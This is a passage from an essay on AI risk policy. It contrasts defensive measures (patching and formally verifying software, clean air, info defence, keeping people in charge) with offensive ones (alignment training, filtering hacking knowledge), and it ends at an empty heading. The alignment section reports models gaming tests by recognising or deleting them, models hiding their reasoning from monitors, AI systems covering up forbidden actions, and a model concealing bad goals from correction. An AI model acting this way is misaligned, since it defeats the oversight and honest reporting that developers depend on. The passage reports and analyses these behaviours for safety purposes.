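An older idea cuts across the line. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a decade before Dai's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably cannot stop a feasible technology with great commercial potential from being developed. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. People can, however, influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others.

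In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, protective gear and diagnostic tests while delaying biological weapons. Speeding up vaccines is a defensive strategy and delaying weapons is an offensive one, but Bostrom treats them as parts of one policy. For AI, the policy could include slowing work on general capabilities and speeding up work on alignment and software repair. Of these, only software repair is defensive.

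Bostrom also included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanotechnology and adequate protection against it. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen objects that this works only if superintelligence doesn't help attackers more than defenders. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, although he has gradually come to find it plausible that using it for protection may be essential. People have therefore used the same principle to argue both for hurrying towards superintelligence and for holding it back, depending on which danger they feared most.

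Anders Sandberg, who co-developed the three-layer scheme, divides protective inventions more finely in *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies, such as locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying its source. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide the same benefit with less risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three categories and also recommends delaying or halting technologies that increase risk.

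These categories correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of strategy, since safety technologies and substitutes change what exists while defensive technologies leave it unchanged. But how a measure is classified can depend on what one counts as part of the dangerous object. Sandberg calls seat belts and airbags defensive because the basic technology of the car stays the same. One could equally say that a car with an airbag is a different and safer car. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* separates such technical improvements from "societal adaptations" such as road safety campaigns and the enforcement of speed limits.

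Nielsen doubts that people can reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive. "One person's offensive technology is another person's defensive technology," he writes, and he finds that well-informed people often disagree, with some calling a technology "obviously" offensive and others calling it "obviously" defensive. Even vaccines can have an offensive use, because an army that has vaccinated its own side can spread the disease with less fear. When Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in the 1980s, critics replied that a country safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and that its enemies would know this.

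Strategies are easier to classify as offensive or defensive than technologies, because a strategy comes with a stated threat and use. A missile shield takes the enemy's missiles as given and protects the people under it, so it is a defensive strategy against those missiles. Critics may still be right that it makes war more likely. Calling a measure defensive describes how it is meant to work but does not establish that it lowers total risk.

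### Six measures that are hard to place

Some of the measures people most often propose for AI don't fit easily on either side. The table sorts them by whether they leave AI as it is and by what they act on.

| Measure | Does it take the AI as given? | What it acts on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | No. It changes the goals of the AI that people build. | The source | Offensive |
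| Filters on a model's answers | No. They change what users can get from the model. | The source | Offensive |
| Hardware that verifies a treaty | No. It helps to enforce limits on what people build. | The source | Offensive, though the same hardware can also protect a victim's computers |
| Human sign-off on automated decisions | Yes. The system stays the same, but its output needs approval. | The organisation that relies on the system | Defensive |
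| Staged release | No. It changes who has the AI, and when. | The source | Offensive, though its purpose is to give defenders time |
| Frontier AI built in order to patch software | Building it does not. Using it afterwards does. | Building acts on the source, patching on the threatened software | Both, one step at a time |

Alignment research is the most awkward case for Bernardi and colleagues. To defend against gradual loss of control, one of the threats they discuss, they suggest requirements for human approval, audits and whistleblower protection. They also suggest that society invest in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people cannot supervise them effectively. That is alignment research, and it is hard to see how it adjusts "other aspects of society" while leaving AI alone.

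Alignment research is offensive under the rule that defence holds AI fixed, and that rule is a better guide than the order of links in the chain. The order may explain why alignment research looks like defence. For this threat, Bernardi and colleagues define "use" as society's growing reliance on AI in general, so anything that stops this reliance from turning into harm comes later in the chain, even if it consists of building a different AI. A defender of the framework might say that the definition fixes an AI's capabilities and not its goals, so that giving a model better goals is allowed. But Bernardi and colleagues count training a model to refuse harmful requests as capability-modifying, and that changes the model's conduct in much the same way.

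Filters raise the question of what counts as the AI. A developer can place a separate program between its model and the public to block dangerous requests or replies. The model keeps all its abilities, so one could compare the filter to an airbag. But customers can reach only the filtered service, so the filter affects which capabilities spread to them. Bernardi and colleagues class filters as capability-modifying for this reason.

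The arms manufacturer could run a very similar program on its incoming email, where it would be defensive. The practical difference is that the criminal can avoid a developer's filter by switching to another company's model, but not the manufacturer's filter, which checks every message regardless of which model wrote it.

Verification hardware has the same double use. Buterin thinks the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down risky AI is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He adds that many of the security technologies needed for protection would also help to verify such a treaty. An inspector needs to know that a chip has no hidden functions to catch a forbidden training run, and a hospital needs to know the same to keep out intruders. Sandberg classifies verification tools as safety technologies, which fits the inspector's use. Research that makes chips easier to check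 serves both uses, so it doesn't need to be assigned to only one.

Human sign-off is a simpler case. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to prevent an autonomous AI from making the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Such a rule changes how an organisation uses a system, but it doesn't stop anyone from building or owning it. If developers had to build the approval step into every model they sold, with no way for customers to switch it off, the rule would become offensive because it would change which products exist.

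Bernardi and colleagues list staged release both as a way to influence diffusion and as a recommendation for carrying out adaptation. The two are consistent, because holding a model back changes who has it and gives everybody else time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports that Anthropic's reason was that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model so good at security research.

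Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls such periods "adaptation buffers". The page for her Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Helen Toner*, describes them as the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its becoming widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that making the most of these buffers is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread of AI. Her proposal is mainly defensive, since it concerns what people do with the time. A company that lengthens the buffer by delaying a release is pursuing an offensive strategy, but the delay is wasted if defenders don't use it.

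According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners used the time to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software with the model by late May. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but now it is verifying, reporting and repairing them. Until somebody repairs the flaws, a list of them doesn't protect the software, and attackers who obtained the list could use it as a guide.

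Whether this project is defensive depends on whether we mean building the model or using it. Willison describes Mythos as a general-purpose model. If Anthropic would have trained it anyway, using it on vulnerable software is defensive, because it takes existing AI as given. But anyone who justifies training a powerful model by its ability to repair software is defending a change to which AI systems exist. They then have to account for everything else the model might do, and for what happens when less careful developers build something similar. Bostrom's case for early superintelligence has the same structure, with much more at stake.

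Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments encourage companies to provide AI for this kind of protective use. They note that the best models may stay ahead of the widely available ones, so defenders could find and repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. But that lead lasts only as long as somebody keeps building better models, so a hospital that relies on it for defense also has an interest in someone else's offensive strategy of building them.

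### Two questions that still sort

Two questions still help draw the line after these cases. The first is whether a measure takes the existing AI as given, and the second is whether it acts on whoever is threatened or on the source of the threat. For most measures, both questions lead to the same classification. Offline backups, for example, take the existing AI as given and protect a threatened hospital, while halting training changes which AI exists and acts on the source of the threat.

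Policing can be defensive, offensive or both. Threatening a gang with prison is a defensive strategy because it acts on the source of the threat while taking the gang's AI as given. If the police raid the gang's office and delete its only copy of the model, the raid is both defensive and offensive, because it acts on the gang and also changes who has the AI.

Whether a measure takes existing AI as given has to be the first question, because the answer shows what the measure depends on. Repairing a hospital's software helps even if a developer in another country ignores every agreement, whereas an agreement achieves very little if developers ignore it. The question also needs a date, because a security programme designed for the models of 2026 could be useless against those of 2030 and still count as defensive.

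Buterin gives a different reason why it matters whether a measure acts on the threatened or on the source of the threat. Measures that act on the source usually require someone to have power over other people, such as a police force, a regulator or a company that decides who may use its model. A family can filter the air in its own house without such power.

This question becomes less useful when people lose control gradually, because there may be no outside attacker. Suppose a ministry lets an AI system decide its cases until none of its officials understands them. The ministry's own habits are then a source of the threat to it. We can still ask whether a remedy leaves the AI as it is. Requiring an official to read and sign every decision does, while banning the sale of such systems to ministries changes who has them.

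## Defensive measures: making humanity harder to harm

The broadest programme for defence is d/acc, which Buterin (2023) set out in *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for many things, particularly defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Buterin was responding partly to the "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. He shares much of their enthusiasm and thinks delay is very harmful, but he wants people to choose which technologies to speed up. His 2025 sequel, *d/acc*, combines these ideas and argues that people should speed up technologies that protect better than they attack, without giving more power to a central authority.

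Buterin thinks that ease of defence and freedom go together, and his favourite example is Switzerland. Its mountains make it hard to invade, so it can leave a great deal of power to its cantons. The open steppes of Eurasia had no such protection, and he calls them the exact opposite of a governance utopia. Similarly, he thinks a more secure internet would give governments less reason to invade people's privacy to track down hackers.

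The sequel considers what happens if people drop one part of the programme. Without the preference for defence, everyone gets powerful tools for attack, and the likely results are a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power permanently. Without decentralisation, the authority in charge may be the danger. Buterin's example is Covid. The virus may have come from research that several governments funded, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that it was airborne. Without acceleration, whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

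### Four fields of defence

Buterin divides defence into four fields, two concerning the physical world and two concerning information. The physical fields are protection against disease and large-scale protection, where he cares more about infrastructure that keeps working when trade stops than about missile shields. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation. He separates the information fields by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. He calls protection cyber defence when agreement is easy, as when somebody empties a stranger's online wallet, and info defence when it is much harder, as when two groups accuse each other of spreading falsehoods.

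In the sequel, he matches three of these fields to ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another.

Nielsen's objection that people cannot reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive also applies here. Buterin accepts that some technologies will be both, and that a technology's role may change over time. He compares defence to freedom, a concept people still use even though they dispute its boundaries. That is a fair answer for air filters and password managers, but it is less reassuring for AI that finds software flaws, which is one of the technologies that matter most.

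The criticism he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said his plan might work over half a century but powerful AI could be only three years away. He replied by proposing legal liability and, if that was not enough, a way to pause the world's largest AI computers. The pause is an offensive strategy. He described both measures as stopgaps to buy time for defence.

Liability can strengthen defense, depending on who has to pay. Buterin suggests making owners liable for any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic harm. If an AI used a hospital's computers to attack a power station, the hospital might owe the power company money, so it would have a reason to secure its computers even if nobody wanted to attack the hospital itself. The rule would work less well on owners with few assets to lose. It would also do little about armies, which Buterin considers the most likely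 source of a disaster, because they usually can't be sued this way.

### Finding and repairing flaws

Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software, so defenders benefit from looking first. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety includes this idea under "societal readiness", which means using AI to strengthen society's defences against misuse of similar AI. This approach has already worked on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 report that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one.

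An organisation that controls its own software can fix security flaws quickly. *AI thinks different* quotes Dario Amodei as writing that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was representative of what other companies were finding. Anthropic wrote or runs those systems and employs people who can change them.

Volunteers maintain many of the open-source libraries that companies build into their products, and they have been slow to fix the flaws found through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. By 2 November 2026 the project had found 37,966 flaws, by Anthropic's count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the 7,349 in Anthropic's public ledger. After removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries,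 he had 5,276 distinct flaws, of which 217, or about 4 per cent, had been fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers without a public fix so far, and had yet to report 193. Since September it had added 4,613 findings to the ledger and marked only 15 as fixed.

The ledger includes only public fixes, so the true number of fixes may be higher, but even the checking of candidate flaws is far behind. On 8 October Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidates, of which its staff had checked about 6,000 by hand. It then released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

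That shifts the checking to people who may have even less time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program cURL, received 45 reports through the project and had analysed 34 by 6 November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low in severity. Garrity concluded that the burden was shifting onto the maintainers the project had promised to help.

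Finding flaws is still useful, because repairing even one serious flaw in a program like cURL protects many organisations at once. But somebody has to pay people, or build AI tools, to confirm reports and write safe repairs, and organisations such as hospitals then have to install the repaired version.

### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which finding flaws one by one cannot do. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. A person or an AI then constructs a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it, and a separate proof checker verifies every step. This extends Szabo's idea of postconditions, which check a program's output each time it runs, by proving in advance that every run will pass the check.

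Suppose a program reads a number from a file and then copies that many characters into a space that holds 100. If the program doesn't reject larger numbers, an attacker can put 5,000 in the file and overwrite the memory beyond that space, which is a classic way to take over a machine. Testers could try ten thousand files without including a number above 100. A proof of safety has to cover every possible number, so an attempt to prove this program safe would fail and reveal the flaw.

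Until recently such proofs were rare because they took so much work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists some of the best-known examples. CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into machine code, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof. The kernel seL4, the innermost part of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

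Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a specification and wrote a proof about the compiled machine code. A separate program, Rocq, then checked the proof, so people didn't have to read it. If Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof.

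The result covers 239 entry points, meaning places where a test feeds data into a library. Claude proved that the program would finish normally from each one, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The bugs that turned up had survived years of ordinary testing. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") mentions a flaw in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Few testers would have tried that, but a proof also covers cases nobody thought to test.

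The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the gain somewhat. The seL4 team proved that their kernel does what its specification describes, which is much harder than proving that a library does not crash. The limits of the new proofs are also specific:

- They cover the chosen entry points, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that they hold only for inputs under 64 megabytes.
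- They apply to programs that do one thing at a time and carry all their own code with them.
- They assume a RISC-V processor and a mathematical model of the Linux operating system, so an error in the model, or a fault in a real chip, could still let an attacker in.
- They rule out crashes and memory errors, but a program can run perfectly smoothly and do the wrong thing.

The limitation to RISC-V may not last. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers an entire x86 program running under Linux. Because the proof applies to the final machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

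The last limit is harder to remove. If the hospital's records program showed any patient's file to anyone who changed a digit in the web address, a proof that the program never crashes could still be correct. Engineers call this a logic bug, because the program breaks a rule that its designers had in mind but may never have written down. In 2026 Anthropic's models found a logic bug in the firmware of a security component called Caliptra that could have let the chip run unverified software. They found another that could have let a Mac user take ownership of protected files.

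In an experiment reported by Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 was very good at checking a rule in a program's code but much worse at identifying which rule mattered. The experiment used 21 known bugs that Anthropic uses as a benchmark. When the model had to work out each program's unwritten rules from its code alone and tried to argue step by step that the code was correct, it rediscovered eight of the bugs. When researchers told it which rule to check, it rediscovered all 21. With a more ordinary code review, the same information raised the score from 11 to 20.

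Engineers who sell verification have drawn a similar lesson. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate part of the company's software into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus consider this excellent bug-finding, but note that it does not prove the software correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the slow part becomes deciding what to prove and modelling the world accurately. Metz adds in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once real people start using a program.

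This suggests proving as much as possible about a small amount of code. Phones already contain separate security chips, and web browsers run each site's programs in a sandbox, where they cannot read the user's other files. If the sandbox works, a bug in a game cannot expose the user's bank details, so engineers can concentrate their proofs on the sandbox itself. In his response to *AI 2027*, Buterin expects that developers will eventually find nearly all the bugs in critical code before releasing it. He makes exceptions for software that hardly matters and for flaws that arise because it is hard to specify what people want.

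Rewriting old code in a safer language is another option. Programs written in C can easily write outside their own memory, while Rust prevents most such errors. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a project called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. Translation removes a large class of flaws without requiring a specification, but it does not fix logic bugs.

### Stopping a disease from spreading

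Biological defence works differently, because human bodies cannot be updated overnight like software. Buterin would like people to clean the air as nineteenth-century engineers cleaned the water, which was mainly how they defeated cholera. Filters, better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps reduce how much virus people breathe in from one another, and they work on any airborne disease, including new ones.

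The next layer is early detection. Laboratories can test sewage for viruses, and software can search public reports for signs of an outbreak. Ordinary PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, so they would miss a new virus, but methods that read whatever genetic material is present could find it. Buterin also wants tests that would tell people within hours that they were infected. The final layer is the immune system, which people could strengthen with vaccines made in local laboratories, perhaps as nasal sprays.

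Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1. Buterin roughly guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5, so that all three layers multiplied together could cut it by a factor of 18.

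If each case of a disease infects 15 others, which is about as contagious as measles, all three measures together would reduce that number to 15 / 18, or 0.83. One case would then lead to about six cases, including itself, before the outbreak ended.

That assumes the measures reach everyone. If each reaches only half of all contacts between infected and healthy people, cleaner air leaves half of the contacts as risky as before and makes the other half a quarter as risky. Average transmission then falls only to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 of its earlier level. The other two measures become less effective in the same way.

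| Measure | Transmission left if it reaches all contacts | Transmission left if it reaches half |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air (cut of 4) | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Immediate warning (cut of 3) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Immune boost (cut of 1.5) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All three together | 0.056 | 0.35 |
| New infections per case, starting from 15 | 0.83 | 5.2 |

At a reproduction number of 5.2, the disease spreads fast. Each measure would have to reach about 97 per cent of contacts to keep the number below 1. This calculation is illustrative and based on one man's guesses. It also assumes that the three effects are independent, which may well be wrong. If the same half of contacts received all three protections, because the offices with good air also had good tests and vaccines, the reproduction number would be 7.9.

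Partial coverage still helps. If each case infects three others, as happened roughly in the early months of Covid, the same half-coverage cuts that number to 1.04, and a little more effort would stop the outbreak. It would also delay the worst of an outbreak of the measles-like disease. Starting from one case, the fifth round of infection would infect about 3,800 people instead of about 760,000, which could give laboratories weeks to prepare a vaccine.

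Measures that nobody has to remember also tend to reduce transmission more. An air filter protects everyone in the building, even people who don't know it is there, whereas a test helps only if the infected person stays at home. In his sequel, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends because 60 per cent of people follow simple advice about masks and isolation. That is enough because heavy air filtering has already prevented much of the transmission.

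Someone has to pay for air filters in buildings where the owner doesn't profit from them. Buterin helped create Balvi, a fund that supports research on clean air, testing and vaccines, after a large sum unexpectedly became available from the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. Balvi requires its projects to be open source because Buterin thinks secrecy damages public trust in medicine.

Other measures come from ordinary public health. Bengio and colleagues list DNA order screening, early detection networks, quarantines, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Governments have used several of these for decades, so there is evidence that they can work against natural outbreaks. It is harder to defend against deliberate attackers, who can choose a germ that the stockpile does not cover or release it in many cities at once. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already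 have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

### Judging what to believe

Some tools for info defence already exist. The social network X has Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. It displays the notes that people from different political camps rate as helpful, instead of the most popular ones, so it is hard for a large faction to take over. Buterin also likes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as an estimate of the probability. He admits that too few people trade on most questions for the prices to mean much.

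Buterin would also like people to have AI helpers that run on their own devices and act only in their interest. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already scans messages on the user's phone and warns about suspicious links and rumours. If a very persuasive AI contacted somebody, such a helper could point out its tricks as it used them. Buterin thinks it would be very hard to get everybody to use one quickly, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most.

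Better engineering may not solve one problem that sets this field apart from cyber defence. A bank can recognise a stolen password, but a helper might be convinced by a wrong argument, just as Dai's fortress owner was. Community Notes relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, which works best for facts that people can look up. It would help much less with a subtle philosophical error that convinced both sides.

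AI could help people make better decisions together. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed speeding up the development of AI tools for forecasting, checking claims, and negotiating and verifying agreements. Two governments that each fear the other will break a treaty might sign it if an AI could inspect both sides' records and report only whether they had complied. Such tools are defensive when they improve judgement, but they could also make offensive strategies possible, such as an agreement to stop training certain models.

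AI may improve public administration too. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could lower the cost of monitoring whether organisations comply with rules, and help overwhelmed government staff. They also note that a system that gives officials a clear view of society could let them watch and control it. Buterin's preference for decentralised tools matters here, since a state that bought such a system for defence would still own it afterwards.

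### Making people more capable

Dai wanted smarter people as well as better tools. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of possible responses to catastrophic AI risk also included enhancing human abilities. In principle, enhancement is a very general defence, because better thinkers would be harder to deceive and would find other defences faster.

Human enhancement is also slow. If parents selected embryos for intelligence in 2027, the children would reach adulthood around 2045. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine, could help people who are already adults, but researchers would first have to show that the devices were safe and then persuade people to get them. Meanwhile, AI developers release noticeably better models every few months. People who expect powerful AI in a few years will therefore find little use for enhancement unless someone first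 delays the AI, which requires an offensive strategy.

Buterin's 2023 essay makes human enhancement a central part of its plan for superintelligence. He fears that people would become something like pets if AI did all the important thinking, even if it treated them well. His path begins with tools that keep people involved at each step, such as a drawing program in which the artist and the AI take turns. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, and might cut the time of each exchange between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might copy their minds into computers, which he calls the ultimate physical defence because anyone could keep a backup.

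Buterin's plan combines defensive and offensive strategies. An interface that strengthens a person is defensive because it leaves AI systems as they are. Persuading companies to build tools instead of independent agents is offensive because it changes which AI systems exist. Buterin acknowledges that some of these steps would be irreversible and that they might widen the gap between powerful people and everyone else. An interface that can write to the brain would also give hackers a way into it that they don't have today, so the security work would have to come first.

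### Keeping people in charge

Brain implants would do little to help a ministry whose officials no longer understand its decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, addresses this danger. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and voters, and that they may stop doing so once AI can fill those roles. A government that raises its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous and content.

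To strengthen human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose faster and more representative democratic processes, so that public decisions can keep up with automated ones. They also suggest AI delegates that argue for one person's interests. A tenant's delegate, for example, could follow every planning meeting in her town and object on her behalf. They also propose requiring that people be able to understand what AI systems produce, which is a defensive measure if a ministry applies it to the documents it accepts but an offensive one if the law applies it to everything developers sell.

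If the tenant can no longer follow the meetings herself, she cannot tell whether her AI delegate represents her well, and her dependence on AI has only shifted to the delegate. Human approval of automated decisions has a similar weakness, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendations without much scrutiny, and an official who signs 400 decisions a day is hardly reading them. Human approval probably works only if officials have enough time and training to disagree, and if someone occasionally checks whether they do.

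### How much is known, and who is paying

Bengio and colleagues sort such protections into four kinds. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe, absorption keeps essential services going during it, recovery restores normal life, and adaptation changes society so that the next shock does less damage. In the hospital, a second proof of identity at login provides resistance, a divided network provides absorption, backups allow recovery, and a requirement to report the attack supports adaptation by letting other hospitals prepare.

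The lack of concrete evidence they noted for protection against AI-enabled cyberattacks extends to most of these measures, and the examples they list come from dangers that did not involve AI. Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are relatively mature. Others, such as software that detects AI-generated images, are at an early stage. The value of teaching the public to recognise such images depends on who is learning and what kind of deception they will face.

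Evidence on how well these measures work is thin because researchers cannot easily measure protection against attacks that have not happened yet, and AI changes while they study it. The measures also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damage to roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. A test of the airports alone would have missed this. Bengio and colleagues recommend trying measures on a small scale, observing the results and adjusting them, which requires people to report serious incidents honestly.

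Researchers are at least giving societal resilience more space. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, the July 2026 edition of the Singapore research priorities, moves it from under "control" to its own chapter, with sections on monitoring how people use AI and on responding to incidents.

Funding is harder to judge. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest commitment by February 2026 was a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to OpenAI, but technical solutions for resilience to AI are only one of several causes it covers. OpenAI itself had committed $50 million to causes including public understanding of AI and economic opportunity, and Anthropic had committed $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint resilience fund of $2 million. The British government's AI Security Institute was awarding grants of up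 to £200,000 each, £4 million in total.

The three company commitments, excluding the Foundation's pledge, total $62 million, and very little of that is for securing software or stopping disease. Private investors put more than 500 times as much, $33.9 billion, into generative AI in 2024. Companies also pay for some defence out of their ordinary budgets, as Anthropic did when it repaired its own systems, so the $62 million understates their total spending on defence.

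Bengio and colleagues give a standard economic reason for the shortfall. The benefits of resilience spread across society, so each company or household that pays for it gets only a small part of them. A landlord who installs good air filters also protects the tenants' colleagues and relatives, who don't pay him for it. Governments can strengthen the incentive to invest by promising in advance to buy a protective product if someone develops it, giving tax credits, or requiring secure software in their contracts. They can also ask AI companies to give defenders early and discounted access to their models, which would help the hospital's security staff but not the volunteer who has 45 reports to read.

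## Offensive measures: changing which AI comes to exist

Defensive measures such as air filters and backups don't make the next AI model any less dangerous. Offensive strategies try to change which models get built, and they vary widely in how much they impose on other people. A company can change how it trains its own model without anyone else's agreement. A cap on training also binds its competitors, and sabotaging a rival's data centre does damage in a country that may never have agreed to any rule. The harsher proposals come mostly from people who doubt that milder ones would restrain every developer.

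### Training better behaviour

Developers usually build a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers to make similar ones more likely. Alignment training mostly uses this second stage to make the model honest and willing to accept correction. It places almost no burden on people outside the developer.

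The basic difficulty is that the reward depends on what the trainer notices. Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass its tests. It can repair the program, delete the tests, or write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Penalising deletion of the tests makes both other methods more likely. If the trainer overlooks the code that recognises the tests, it earns as much reward as an honest repair and may take less work. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who co-invented a standard way of training models on human feedback, argues that this happens in practice. He says that current methods produce models that seek high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He does not think developers can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

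Anthropic reported a more hopeful result in May 2026. Its researchers trained older Claude models to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Stories about AI systems behaving admirably also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. None of this material looked much like the tests. Training the models on cases similar to the test improved their scores on it but not on separate audits. The researchers concluded that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone.

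That success doesn't seem to have been typical. In December, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model might therefore learn to be scrupulous in conversation but still act recklessly twenty hours into a hacking exercise.

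Developers could tolerate patchy training if they reliably caught the failures, but catching them is getting harder too. Developers often look for failures by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not supposed to take. Lindsey's team now puts more effort into inspecting models' internal activity directly.

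In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models pretty well aligned, but said he was still very worried about future ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave one reason to worry in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. A sufficiently clever model with bad goals might realise that its developers would correct it if they knew, and hide those goals until it no longer had to. Developers learn from most mistakes by seeing them and trying again, but they would not see this one in time.

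Even perfect alignment training would protect people only from the models whose developers used it. A careful company cannot align its competitors' models, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it further for another purpose.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning how to do harm. If the model hasn't learned how to break into a computer, it matters less whether its goals are good or whether a criminal can persuade it to break its rules. This also works for models that anyone can download.

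In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot then tested how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. The model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without these precautions.

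The filter made the model fail twice as often. But The Next Web reported that Kimi's previous version had scored only 33 per cent. Without the filter, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, and the filter removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The remaining gain probably came from general programming ability. Someone who understands a program very well can often see how to break it, so a developer cannot remove all hacking skill without making the model a worse programmer. Filtering might work better for knowledge that few other tasks require, such as how to handle a particular pathogen.

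Moonshot said it aimed not to release a model that extended "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The filter may well have met that modest goal. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A filter weakens that use as well, because a hospital looking for flaws in its records program needs much the same skill as the gang does.

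Researchers at Anthropic have studied a possible way around this trade-off. They confine knowledge that people could use for good or harm to modules within a model that the developer can switch on or off. The hospital's security staff could then use a version with the hacking module switched on, while other customers used one without it. The developer would still have to decide whom to trust, and this would not stop a competitor from leaving every module on for everyone.

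### Building an off switch

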